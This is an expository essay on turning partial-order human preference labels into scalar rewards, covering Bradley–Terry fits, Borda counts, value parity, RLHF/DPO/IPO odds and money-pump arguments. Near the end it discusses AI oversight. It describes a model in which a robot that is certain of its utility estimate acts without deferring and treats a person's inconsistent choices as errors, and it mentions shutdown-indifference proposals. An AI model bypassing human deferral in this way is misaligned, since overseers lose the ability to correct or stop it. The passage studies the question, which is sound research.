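A common remedy for scores that grow without limit is to add a penalty on their size, for instance λ/2 times the sum of their squares, where λ is a positive constant. The result for the running example can be worked out by hand. Each label pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down by the same amount, so the labels never change the total score of {a, b} or of {c, d, e}. The penalty makes both totals zero. By symmetry, b = −a, d = 0 and e = −c. Setting the remaining derivatives to zero gives

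λa = σ(−2a) and λc = σ(−c).

Because σ(−2x) is smaller than σ(−x) for positive x, the solution for a is smaller than the solution for c. With λ = 0.1, for example, a scores about 1.06 and c about 1.63. The ranking is therefore c ≻ a ≻ d ≻ b ≻ e for every positive λ. A different penalty could give a different ranking.

Without a penalty, the scores depend on the path training takes before the developer stops it. In 2018 Daniel Soudry and colleagues analyzed linear models trained with a logistic loss by gradient descent, the standard method of lowering the loss in small steps. They proved that if some setting of the weights gets every label right, the weights grow without limit but their direction converges. The limiting direction is that of the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that give every label a gap of at least one.

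A model with one free score per response is a linear model of this kind, so we can apply the theorem to the running example. The smallest scores with a gap of one between a and b are 0.5 and −0.5. The smallest scores with gaps of at least one along c ≻ d ≻ e are 1, 0 and −1. Together they are

c = 1, a = 0.5, d = 0, b = −0.5, e = −1.

These five scores are derived from the theorem, not measured in a training run. They give the same ranking as the penalty, with c above a.

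c scores higher than a because it is at the top of a longer chain. If annotators also preferred b to a sixth response f, the scores in a's group would be 1 for a, 0 for b and −1 for f, and a would tie with c. If they then preferred f to a seventh response, a would rise to 1.5 and overtake c. These extra labels only compare responses that are worse than a, and nobody has compared a with c.

The starting scores can also matter. Training on the labels never changes either group's total score, so any initial advantage of {a, b} over {c, d, e} persists. The theorem implies that c still eventually overtakes a, because the gaps keep growing. But they grow only logarithmically with the number of training steps, so a developer who stops early may end up with a ranked first.

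### What shared features do

In practice, a reward model computes a response's score from features of the text instead of storing a separate score for each response, so it can score responses that no annotator has seen. Sun and colleagues note that statisticians have used this approach since the 1970s to rate sports teams before they have played many matches. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the preferred response's features and the rejected one's.

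Suppose a reward has two features, accuracy and length, and is fitted to a single labelled pair. The winner has an accuracy of 3 and a length of 1, written (3, 1), and the loser is (1, 1). Their difference is (2, 0), so gradient descent from zero puts all the weight on accuracy. The reward then ranks an unlabelled response at (2, 5) below the winner because it is less accurate, even though it is much longer.

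Now suppose the winner had been slightly longer, (3, 2), while the loser was still (1, 1). The difference is (2, 1), so the weight for accuracy grows twice as much as the weight for length. With weights of 2 for accuracy and 1 for length, the winner scores 8 and the loser 3. The unlabelled response scores 2 × 2 + 5 = 9, so it ranks above the winner. But the judge may not have cared about length at all. Weights of 1 for accuracy and 0 for length would also get this label right, and they would rank the unlabelled response below the winner.

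Reward models are meant to generalise in this way, and they often do. Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons, a neural network can predict preference probabilities accurately if the true reward is smooth enough and training finds a good enough fit. Their analysis assumes that every response has a fixed true utility, so it does not cover responses that are really incomparable.

Random initial weights can also affect the ranking. In the example with the winner (3, 2), gradient descent changes the weights only in the direction (2, 1). Suppose the weights start at 0.1 for accuracy and −0.2 for length. These starting weights add nothing to the gap between the labelled responses, so training never removes their effect. The unlabelled response (2, 5) then scores higher than the winner only once the labelled gap exceeds 3.5 points, a predicted probability of 97 percent. If training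 stops earlier, models started from zero and from (0.1, −0.2) both rank the labelled pair correctly but rank the open pair in opposite orders.

The random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data, seems to matter most where preference differences are subtle. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained reward models with five seeds and scored them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of reward-model accuracy. The spread in the overall score was about 0.011, but on one part of the benchmark it was 0.072, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of resolving subtle preference differences. Spreads in average accuracy can hide disagreements about individual pairs, because two models with equal accuracy may be wrong about different pairs.

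*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes a more controlled design. The researchers partly trained one reward model, froze the underlying language model, and then trained ten separate linear layers on the same features and preference data. They estimated uncertainty by the variance of the ten scores for a response. This variance measures disagreement about rankings only imperfectly, because adding the same constant to all of one model's scores changes the variance but not the ranking.

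### When the reward reverses a unanimous preference

So far the fitted scores have respected every label, and the resulting ranking has been a linear extension of the data. With shared features, the scores can contradict some labels even if the labels come from judges with consistent rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a simple example in which three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them only in ascending or descending order of that feature, so the other four rankings are impossible.

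The failure can also occur when a linear reward could have satisfied everyone. As Nasipuri and colleagues report, Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that fitting a linear reward with any of a broad class of convex losses, including Bradley–Terry, can rank y above x when every judge prefers x to y. A small case worked by hand shows how. Four judges value a response at three times its first feature minus its second, and a fifth judge values it at three times its second feature minus its first. All five compare the same three pairs:

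| Pair | First response's advantage on feature 1 | On feature 2 | Judges who prefer the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 2 | 0 | 4 of 5 |
| s and t | 0 | 1 | 1 of 5 |
| x and y | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 of 5 |

The best Bradley–Terry fit has a weight of 0.78 on the first feature and −1.09 on the second. These weights give x a score about 0.03 lower than y's, although all five judges prefer x.

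The first two pairs largely determine these weights. Matching their four-to-one splits alone would require gaps of log 4, or about 1.39 points. Since p and q are two units apart on the first feature, a weight of 0.69 produces that gap. But s and t are only one unit apart on the second feature, so the weight there has to be −1.39. The fitted penalty on the second feature is therefore too large because of the spacing between s and t, not how strongly anyone dislikes the feature. The unanimous label pulls the weights back only a little, because x and y have nearly the same features.

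More flexible formulas do not remove the problem in general. Nasipuri and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that polynomial rewards of bounded degree can also reverse unanimous preferences, unless the comparisons cover the directions of the feature space evenly. Their method adds an individual correction to each response's linear score and minimises the total correction needed to respect the unanimous preferences. These corrections exist only for responses in the dataset, so a developer must score new responses with the linear part alone. The method therefore also penalises each comparison that the linear part gets wrong. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, this reduced violations of unanimous and majority preferences by 16 percent compared with a linear Bradley–Terry fit.

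These theorems concern formulas over fixed features. When a developer trains the whole network, its features change and it can represent many more rankings. The theorems show that a reward model with low loss is not guaranteed to respect unanimous preferences, but they do not establish how often large reward models violate them.

### Pooled judges and the Borda count

If every response has its own free score and the judges compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses in the same order as the Borda count. In the Borda count, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century, each judge gives a response one point for every response ranked below it, and the totals determine the ranking. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that a Bradley–Terry fit with a penalty on the size of the scores produces this ranking.

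The proof takes a few lines. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. Without the penalty, this means that for every response y,

the sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all other responses z = the sum of the shares of judges who prefer y to z.

The right-hand side is the Borda total of y divided by the number of judges. The left-hand side is larger for a response with a higher score, so the scores and the Borda totals must be in the same order. A penalty adds a multiple of r(y) to the left-hand side, which does not affect the argument.

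For the two judges behind the running example (a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e and c ≻ d ≻ e ≻ a ≻ b), the Borda totals are 6 for c, 5 for a, 4 for d, 3 for b and 2 for e. These totals give the ranking c ≻ a ≻ d ≻ b ≻ e, which gradient descent also produced when the data contained only the agreed pairs.

The Borda count never reverses a unanimous preference, because a response that every judge ranks higher gets more points from each of them. But it can reverse a majority preference. If three judges rank x ≻ y ≻ z and two rank y ≻ z ≻ x, then y gets 7 points and x gets 6, although three of the five judges prefer x to y.

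The order of two responses can also depend on which other responses the developer sampled. In the running example, the two judges disagree about a and c. The fit ranks c above a because the second judge puts d and e between them, while the first judge puts only b there. If the developer had sampled only a, b and c, the totals would be 3 for a, 2 for c and 1 for b. The fit would then rank a above c, even though neither judge had changed their opinion of the two.

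## What does a single score assert that the partial order did not?

In the running example, gradient descent produced the scores c = 1, a = 0.5, d = 0, b = −0.5 and e = −1. The labels established only that a ≻ b and c ≻ d ≻ e. The scores also imply that c is better than a, that the gap between c and a is half the gap between a and b, and that c is the single best response.

### Equal scores and open pairs

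Equal scores cannot represent the open pairs in the running example, because if d tied with both a and b, then a and b would also tie. Equal scores can represent open pairs only if no option is open against both members of a ranked pair. The options then form layers, and every option in one layer ranks above every option in the next. For example, a judge who only picks the best of five responses puts one response in the top layer and four in the bottom.

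Even then, a tie is a stronger claim than the label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates the difference with a case from Joseph Raz. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

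Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument. It has three premises:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, which contradicts the third premise. So A is neither better than B, nor worse than B, nor equally good. Duncan Luce had published a similar argument about preferences in 1958 and attributed it to Howard Raiffa.

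The running example has the same structure, with b as A, a as A+ and d as B. Whether the premises are true depends on why the pairs are open. If two judges disagree about how a and b compare with d, their shared ranking satisfies all three premises. If nobody has compared a or b with d, we don't know whether the first and third premises hold, and more labels might show that b and d are equally good.

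Philosophers also disagree about what the argument proves. Some think one of the three ordinary relations always holds, but people sometimes can't tell which. On this view a correct score exists, and if A and B tie, the person has failed to notice that A+ is better than B. Others, including John Broome, think "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is, so there may be no definite answer about which relation holds. Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness and argues against that explanation separately.

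Chang holds that two items can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such items "on a par", as in her example of the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. If she is right, it is unclear how ordinary utility functions could represent a rational person's preferences. A partial order does not fully represent them either, because it does not distinguish a pair on a par from a pair that cannot be compared at all.

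For reward training, the practical difference between these views is whether a better score exists. If the gaps in the partial order come from ignorance, more information could reveal that score. On the other views, any exact score decides something that the facts about value leave open.

Some labelling forms don't record whether an annotator found two responses approximately equal or was unsure which was better. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models on graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", with a single middle level for both cases. They learn a threshold t and train the model to keep the score gap below t for middle-level pairs and above t for ranked ones.

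If all six open pairs in the running example get the middle label, no scores can separate them from the ranked pairs by a fixed margin. Such scores exist only when the partial order is a semiorder, and the running example is not one.

Giving each response an interval of values doesn't work either, if one response beats another only when its whole interval is higher. Since a ≻ b, the bottom of a's interval must be above the top of b's. Since b is open against c, the top of b's interval must be at least as high as the bottom of c's, which is above the top of d's because c ≻ d. So a would beat d, a comparison the data leave open. Chang argues more generally in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that intervals of value cannot represent items on a par.

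A developer could also use the small-improvement argument to check a "tie" label, by correcting a minor error in one of the two responses and asking the annotator again. If the annotator now prefers the corrected response, the two were probably about equal. If the annotator notices the correction but still can't choose, the label probably did not mean that the responses were equally good.

### How score gaps become odds

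A total order has no sizes, but the policy's training depends on them. For one prompt, RLHF chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where both sums run over all possible responses. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

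β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so π* is the best policy. Its odds between two responses are

π*(x)/π*(y) = π_ref(x)/π_ref(y) × exp((r(x) − r(y))/β).

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write each of the five responses and β = 0.1. The reward gap of 0.5 between c and a then makes the trained model favor c over a by odds of exp(5), or 148 to 1. Yet c is above a in only 6 of the 10 extensions, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that only 62 percent of judges would prefer c, or odds of 1.6 to 1. Training raises these predicted odds to the power 1/β, here the tenth power.

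| β | Odds of c against a | Probability of c | Probability of a | Probability of b, d or e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 64% | 23% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 22,026 to 1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | under 0.0001% |

Doubling all the scores leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect as halving β. Consistent labels do not determine the scale of the scores, which depends on the penalty on the scores or on when training stops.

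A developer can adjust β to compensate for the overall scale, but not for the size of one gap relative to another. The gap between c and a is half the gap between c and d, so the policy's odds of c against a are the square root of its odds of c against d. If the developer sets β so that the odds of c against d are 100 to 1, a preference the labels support, the odds of c against a will be 10 to 1.

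The reference model can offset or strengthen this effect. If it produces output a 148 times as often as output c, the trained policy with β = 0.1 will produce them equally often.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, but it still gives a score to every response the policy can write. The score is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is the formula above solved for r(y), up to a constant.

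### When the penalty stops working

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that near-certain labels can make the KL penalty ineffective. If every judge prefers y to y′, the Bradley–Terry model can match this only with an infinite score gap. The odds formula then gives y′ zero probability for any value of β.

A sample of labels can be unanimous even when the judges are not. If 80 percent of them prefer y, five independent labels will all favour y about a third of the time. With only one label for each pair, as in most reward data, the sample for that pair is always unanimous. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected by this than DPO because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks this protection.

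Open pairs are affected too. In the running example, no label compares a and c, but unpenalised training still makes the gap between c and a grow, about half as fast as the gaps between labelled neighbours. The gap becomes infinite in the limit, and the best policy for those scores never produces a, for any β.

As a remedy, Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which maximises the probability that a judge prefers the policy's response to one drawn from a fixed distribution μ, again with a KL penalty. The score of y is then the average share of judges who prefer it to a response from μ. This share is between 0 and 1, so the policy's odds between two responses can be at most exp(1/β) times the reference odds.

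Suppose μ draws two responses equally often and every judge prefers the first. If we count a comparison of a response with itself as one half, their average shares are 3/4 and 1/4. With equal reference probabilities, the odds of the first response over the second are 1.6 to 1 for β = 1 and 148 to 1 for β = 0.1. The penalty again limits the preference for the first response, although that preference is still strong when β is small.

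IPO must also rank the open pairs. If μ draws responses equally often, IPO's scores are rescaled Borda totals, so like Borda totals they depend on which responses are sampled. For the two judges behind the running example, with β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the policy makes c 2.7 times as likely as a if μ draws all five responses, but a 5.3 times as likely as c if μ draws only a, b and c. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to study such effects because IPO's solution separates the influence of sampling from that of the reference model.

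Later papers disagree about how well IPO controls the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that IPO's squared loss discourages the ratio between two responses' probabilities from moving far from its value under the reference policy, and concludes that this keeps the policy regularised. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that the loss controls only these ratios, not each response's probability. When there are too few comparisons, which it says is almost always the case, many policies fit the data equally well, and some are far from the reference policy.

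The running example supports the objection. If the data compare only a with b, c with d and d with e, we can multiply the probabilities of both a and b by 1,000 and rescale all five to add up to 1. This keeps the ratio within each compared pair the same, so the loss does not change. Azar and colleagues prove that the best policy is unique, but they assume that μ can produce every response the reference model can, and that the loss covers all pairs drawn from μ. Their proof therefore does not apply when whole groups of responses have no comparisons between them.

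Another response is to make the training target more cautious. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) replaces uncertain preferences with conservative estimates. This could weaken the effect of a doubtful comparison, but the developer must already know how uncertain each preference is. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) instead uses the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between distributions, to prevent the policy from over-optimising.

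### Several maximal options, one winner

Both a and c are maximal in the running example, but a scalar reward with no ties puts only one of them on top.

The loss is complete in best-of-n selection, which samples n responses and returns the one with the highest score. With the scores above, it never returns a if the sample also contains c. A gap of 0.001 would have the same effect as one of 0.5, because selection uses only the order of the scores. If six sampled programs each pass a different two of four tests, all six are maximal under Pareto dominance, but best-of-n returns only one.

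Drago and colleagues explain that a single behaviour that is best on every objective is typically unattainable, so reinforcement learning with several objectives usually aims to find all the behaviours that no other behaviour dominates, rather than one best behaviour. A selection program based on a partial order could likewise return both a and c and let a user choose between them.

Training several scalar rewards with different weights can recover some, but not always all, of the lost options. Suppose three responses have safety and helpfulness values of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another. If safety has weight w and helpfulness has weight 1 − w, the third response always scores 0.4, while the better of the other two scores at least 0.5. By Szpilrajn's theorem, some total order that extends the partial order puts the third response first, but no weighted sum does.

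The harm this does depends on how much the maximal options differ in value. If a and c have nearly the same value and nobody has compared them, choosing the worse one loses at most the small difference between them, so a user who needs one good answer has little reason to object to an arbitrary choice. The same is true when judges have compared them carefully and found them about equally good.

This defence fails if each option is much better in some respect. Of the two judges behind the running example, one ranks a first and c third, while the other ranks c first and a fourth. Always returning c means the second judge always gets their favourite response and the first judge never does. Similarly, if a is a safer driving route and c is a faster one, a may be much safer even though neither route dominates.

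### Reading a gap as doubt

A small gap between two scores means a predicted preference near 50 percent, so people who see only the scores might hope that small gaps mark the open pairs. The table sorts the ten pairs in the running example by gap size.

| Score gap | Ranked pairs | Open pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | a and c, a and d, b and d, b and e |
| 1 | a and b, c and d, d and e | none |
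| 1.5 | none | a and e, b and c |
| 2 | c and e | none |

If we treat score gaps below 0.75 as doubtful, we find four of the six pairs that the partial order leaves open. To find the other two, we would need a cut-off above 1.5, which would also mark three ranked pairs as doubtful.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether score gaps reveal disagreement in real data. They used MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000), which both include individual judgements from several annotators. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs with only ties and slight preferences. By this definition, 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs were diverging.

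When the researchers examined samples by hand, they found that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an unclear request influenced over 75 percent of the disagreements, so most of the disagreement did not look like carelessness. Errors in the responses contributed to disagreement in 14 percent of the MultiPref sample and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset and used small score gaps to predict which of 500 held-out pairs were diverging. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen diverging pair as more likely to be diverging than a randomly chosen pair with high agreement. Guessing gives 0.5. In the table, "majority labels" means training on the majority's verdict for each pair, and "all labels" means training on every annotator's judgement.

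| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance for each response | 0.615 | 0.582 |

Two larger published reward models, tested only on MultiPref, reached 0.400 and 0.494. For all these scalar models, using a small gap to detect disagreement worked no better than guessing, and sometimes slightly worse. Models that also predicted a variance detected disagreement better and were no less accurate at predicting which response people preferred, but they were still far from reliable. The best result, 0.648 on HelpSteer2, came from a model that predicted how many annotators would give a response each rating from 1 to 5.

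The scalar models' predictions contained some information about ties. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels assigned its favoured response an average preference probability of 79 percent when annotators agreed on a winner, and 66 percent when most of them called the pair a tie. When the model was trained on all labels, the averages were 67 and 58 percent. A prediction near 50 percent can therefore suggest that two responses are similar in quality, but it does not show whether people disagree about them.

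A language model used as a judge had the same weakness. On MultiPref, it named a winner in 73.1 percent of pairs with high agreement, 42.6 percent of agreed ties and 73.8 percent of diverging pairs. The contrast was smaller on HelpSteer2, where the figures were 64.6, 51.9 and 57.3 percent. Its choices were also far from random. When annotators disagreed about a pair in which one response complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying response 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent.

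These experiments used models from 2024, and the researchers' own reward models were fairly small, with 8 billion parameters. A better reward model could give more informative gaps between scores. If many judges compared every pair and the Bradley–Terry model described their choices correctly, the reward model would predict a 50 percent preference where the judges split evenly. Training on every judgement matters because a majority vote gives a three-to-one split the same label as a unanimous decision.

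Even with unlimited data, a scalar score cannot represent doubt about every open pair in the running example. Suppose a judge picks at random when forced to choose between d and either a or b, as Benavoli and colleagues describe. Then d will win close to 50 percent of its comparisons with each. A Bradley–Terry model can match both results only by giving a, b and d the same score, which contradicts the judge's steady preference for a over b. Even when the model predicts 50 percent for a single pair, that prediction doesn't distinguish divided judges from indifferent ones.

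An accurate prediction keeps both responses in an open pair common after policy training if it is close enough to 50 percent. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, a predicted preference of 51 percent becomes odds of 1.5 to 1 in the trained policy, but 55 percent becomes 7 to 1 and 60 percent becomes 58 to 1. With β = 1, 60 percent becomes only 1.5 to 1, but the larger penalty also makes the policy follow the judges' clear preferences less closely.

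## Must one ranking be chosen, and are some choices better than others?

Users of a trained model want one answer, so in the running example the developer or the model must eventually pick a or c. A coin toss could settle that single choice without a ranking. The usual argument for a complete ranking is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can make a series of swaps that leaves it with something worse than it already had.

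### How an agent can swap a for b

Suppose the only options are a, b and c, where a ≻ b and c is not ranked against either. An agent holds a and knows that it will receive two offers.

1. It can swap a for c. Neither is better, so its preferences give it no reason to refuse.
2. If it has accepted, it can swap c for b. Again neither is better, so it has no reason to refuse.

An agent that accepts both offers ends up with b, although it could have kept a. Ruth Chang suggested this argument in 1997. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls it the single-souring money pump because his b is a "soured" copy of a, identical except for some small loss. The loss could be a payment, so the agent can end up paying for something it already owned.

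If a is preferred to b and c is not ranked against either, an agent might trade a for c and then c for b, ending up worse off. Any linear extension prevents this. An agent that ranks c ≻ a ≻ b accepts the first trade and refuses the second, while one that ranks a above c refuses the first. This is a reason to have some complete ranking, but not to prefer one extension to another.

The agent's preferences permit both swaps but require neither. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and grants that it is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the agent may stop at c and leave the exploiter with a. He still holds that knowingly paying for what one could have kept for free is irrational. He also argues that if an agent's preferences and beliefs are rational, an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice.

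It is hard to say which choice that would be. Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available, not on what the agent gave up earlier. An agent that has never held a may rationally choose b over c, so on this assumption an agent that has just given up a may do so too. If the first swap is also permissible, the fault must be in the preferences.

### Replies to the money pump

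Theories of rational choice do not have to assume completeness. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who axiomatised expected utility, acknowledged that it may be more realistic to leave some pairs unranked (quoted in Karni and Vierø). Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a parallel theory that allows unranked pairs. He considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms because he found it hard to accept even as a standard for rational people.

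In Aumann's theory, a utility function gives x a higher value than y whenever x ≻ y, but a higher value does not imply a preference. Several different functions can therefore fit the same preferences, and an agent that maximises one of them has chosen one completion of those preferences. In a correction, Aumann (1964) withdrew the original version of one of his theorems. The theorem still holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger version of one of his assumptions.

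Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes the claim, often made in writing on AI safety, that theorems show an agent must either maximise expected utility or follow strategies that are worse than others available to it. Thornley argues that the theorems usually cited do not show this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes complete preferences and does not mention bad strategies. The complete class theorem does concern such strategies, but it also assumes complete preferences.

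Money pump arguments rely on further assumptions, and Thornley rejects one of them. An agent can adopt the policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping a for c, it refuses b, which is worse than a. Refusing b doesn't go against any of its preferences, because b is not better than c.

Thornley proves that the policy never requires such a sacrifice if strict preferences are transitive and the agent foresees all the offers. Suppose the agent turned down x and now faces y and z. The policy forbids y because x ≻ y, and this leaves the agent worse off only if y ≻ z. In that case x ≻ z by transitivity, so both remaining options are worse than x, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept x.

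Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this idea into a formal rule for whole plans. The agent considers the plans acceptable now and discards any that was worse than another plan available earlier. Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance events affect the outcome. The agent's preferences must be Suzumura-consistent but need not be transitive.

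These replies require the agent to remember or plan, so they conflict with Gustafsson's assumption that past options are irrelevant. The argument depends on that assumption, but it seems reasonable to refuse b because one has just given up a. Anyone who accepts this reason can keep the gap in their preferences.

### Does the agent gain by closing the gap?

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy below both and David ranks it above both. Their shared preferences have the same structure as before, with pepperoni as a, mushroom as b and anchovy as c. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom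 to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

The pair could gain by adopting a ranking in advance. Suppose they start with b or c, each with probability 1/2, and then receive one offer, which is equally likely to be a or c. If they accept only strict improvements, they end up with a, b and c with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If they adopt the ranking a ≻ c ≻ b in advance, the probabilities are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. The chance of c is the same, but they now get a instead of b a quarter of the time, and both of them prefer a to b.

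The same contract would harm David if offers of a were three times as common as offers of c, because his chance of ending up with c, his favourite of the three, would fall from 1/2 to 1/4. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by choosing the ranking at random. The two parties to the contract can adopt a ≻ c ≻ b with probability 1/3 and c ≻ a ≻ b with probability 2/3. The chance of c then stays at 1/2, and a again replaces b.

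The gain depends on the pair's initial rule of refusing every swap that is not a strict improvement. An agent that plans ahead can make the same swaps without changing its preferences. Before the offers arrive, planning to accept them is better than planning to refuse them, because accepting replaces some chance of b with the same chance of a. Petersen's rule therefore excludes the plan to refuse.

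Wentworth and Lorell also list weak points in their own argument. John and David must agree about which offers are likely, and they have to ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. If their preferences have many gaps, several contracts may be possible, and they have to bargain over which one to sign.

A planning agent may nevertheless come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Once it has swapped a for c, it always refuses b, and an observer might conclude that it prefers c to b. Petersen likens the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as easily have gone to the water.

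For agents that did not foresee their later options, Petersen proves that preference gaps close only if new options appear, and that the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the preferences can be completed. This settles what the agent prefers, but an operator has to deal with what it does after it has picked a plan. The distinction matters to both sides because Thornley has proposed making AI agents safe to shut down by giving them no preference between outcomes in which shutdown happens at different times.

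### Incomplete preferences and human oversight

In the December 2025 paper that criticised forced labels, Benavoli and colleagues also argue that AI safety requires incomplete preferences. Their model is a game between a person and a robot whose only aim is to maximise the person's utility. The person sends the robot a list of choices, from which it estimates what she values. The robot then considers a new action x. It can carry out x, leave things as they are, or defer to the person, who either allows x or switches the robot off.

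Whether the robot should defer to the person depends on how often she makes mistakes and how uncertain the robot is. If the robot is certain that x would gain one point, but the person judges such cases correctly only 84 percent of the time, deferring is worth 0.84 points on average and acting is worth 1, so the robot acts. If the robot thinks x has a 60 percent chance of gaining a point and a 40 percent chance of losing one, acting is worth 0.2 and deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.44, so it defers. If the person never makes mistakes, deferring is at least as good as acting in both cases.

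Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences, to test the effect of uncertainty. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, while robots that also represented their uncertainty sometimes did.

Forced choices enter the model as an apparent source of mistakes. Suppose the person cares about two criteria and x is better than y by Δ₁ on the first and Δ₂ on the second, where a negative number means that x is worse. If she has to choose, she weighs the criteria by w and 1 − w, but w varies randomly around an average t. For small variations, the probability that she chooses x is approximately

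Φ((tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ is the standard deviation of w. If the criteria agree, she is almost perfectly consistent. If x is one point better on the first criterion and one point worse on the second, with t = 0.55 and τ = 0.05, she chooses x 84 percent of the time and y 16 percent of the time. A robot that assumes a single utility treats the 16 percent as errors, and if it is also certain of its estimate, it has no reason to defer.

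As a remedy, the paper proposes letting the person report that x and y are incomparable and having the robot learn a separate utility for each criterion. The robot then compares actions by Pareto dominance. The paper proves that if the person is rational, deferring is never dominated by acting or by doing nothing.

This guarantee is limited, because an action that is not dominated need not be better than the others, and the theorem does not determine which action the robot takes when its options are incomparable. The model also assumes that the robot shares the person's goals, that it knows how her errors are distributed, and that she keeps the status quo unless x is better. The result also does not show that forced labels always remove oversight, since the uncertain robot in the calculation above deferred to someone who was wrong 16 percent of the time.

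The variation in w is essential too. A person who always used w = 0.55 would choose x every time and look rational. The robot would learn a complete ranking from her choices, with no sign that she considered the pair incomparable.

### Averaging over all the extensions

A developer who wants a complete ranking needs a rule for choosing one. One such rule, mean position, treats all linear extensions as equally likely and ranks each option by its average place in them. Harris mentions its use for ranking consumer products and athletes when some comparisons are missing. In the running example, a response's mean position is 1 plus the sum of its shares.

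| Response | Share of extensions with each other response above it | Mean position |
|---|---|---|
| c | a 0.4, b 0.1 | 1.5 |
| a | c 0.6, d 0.3, e 0.1 | 2 |
| d | c 1, a 0.7, b 0.3 | 3 |
| b | a 1, c 0.9, d 0.7, e 0.4 | 4 |
| e | c 1, d 1, a 0.9, b 0.6 | 4.5 |

The ranking is c ≻ a ≻ d ≻ b ≻ e. Ranking by mean position always respects the known rankings, because if x ≻ y, then x is above y in every extension and so has a better average. It also cannot produce cycles, since it gives each option a number. Ranking each pair by the majority of extensions can produce cycles. Peter Fishburn found partial orders in which most extensions put x above y, most put y above z, and most put z above x.

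The rule's weakness is that it handles missing comparisons by assuming that all linear extensions are equally likely. When an order consists of separate chains, the members of each chain spread out evenly on average, so the top of a chain of k options has a mean position of (n + 1)/(k + 1), where n is the total number of options. Response c comes first because its chain is longer. Extra labels at the bottom of a's chain therefore have the same effect as under gradient descent. Adding one response below b ties a with c at 1.75, and adding a second puts a ahead, at 1.6 compared with 2 for c.

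### Weights and priorities

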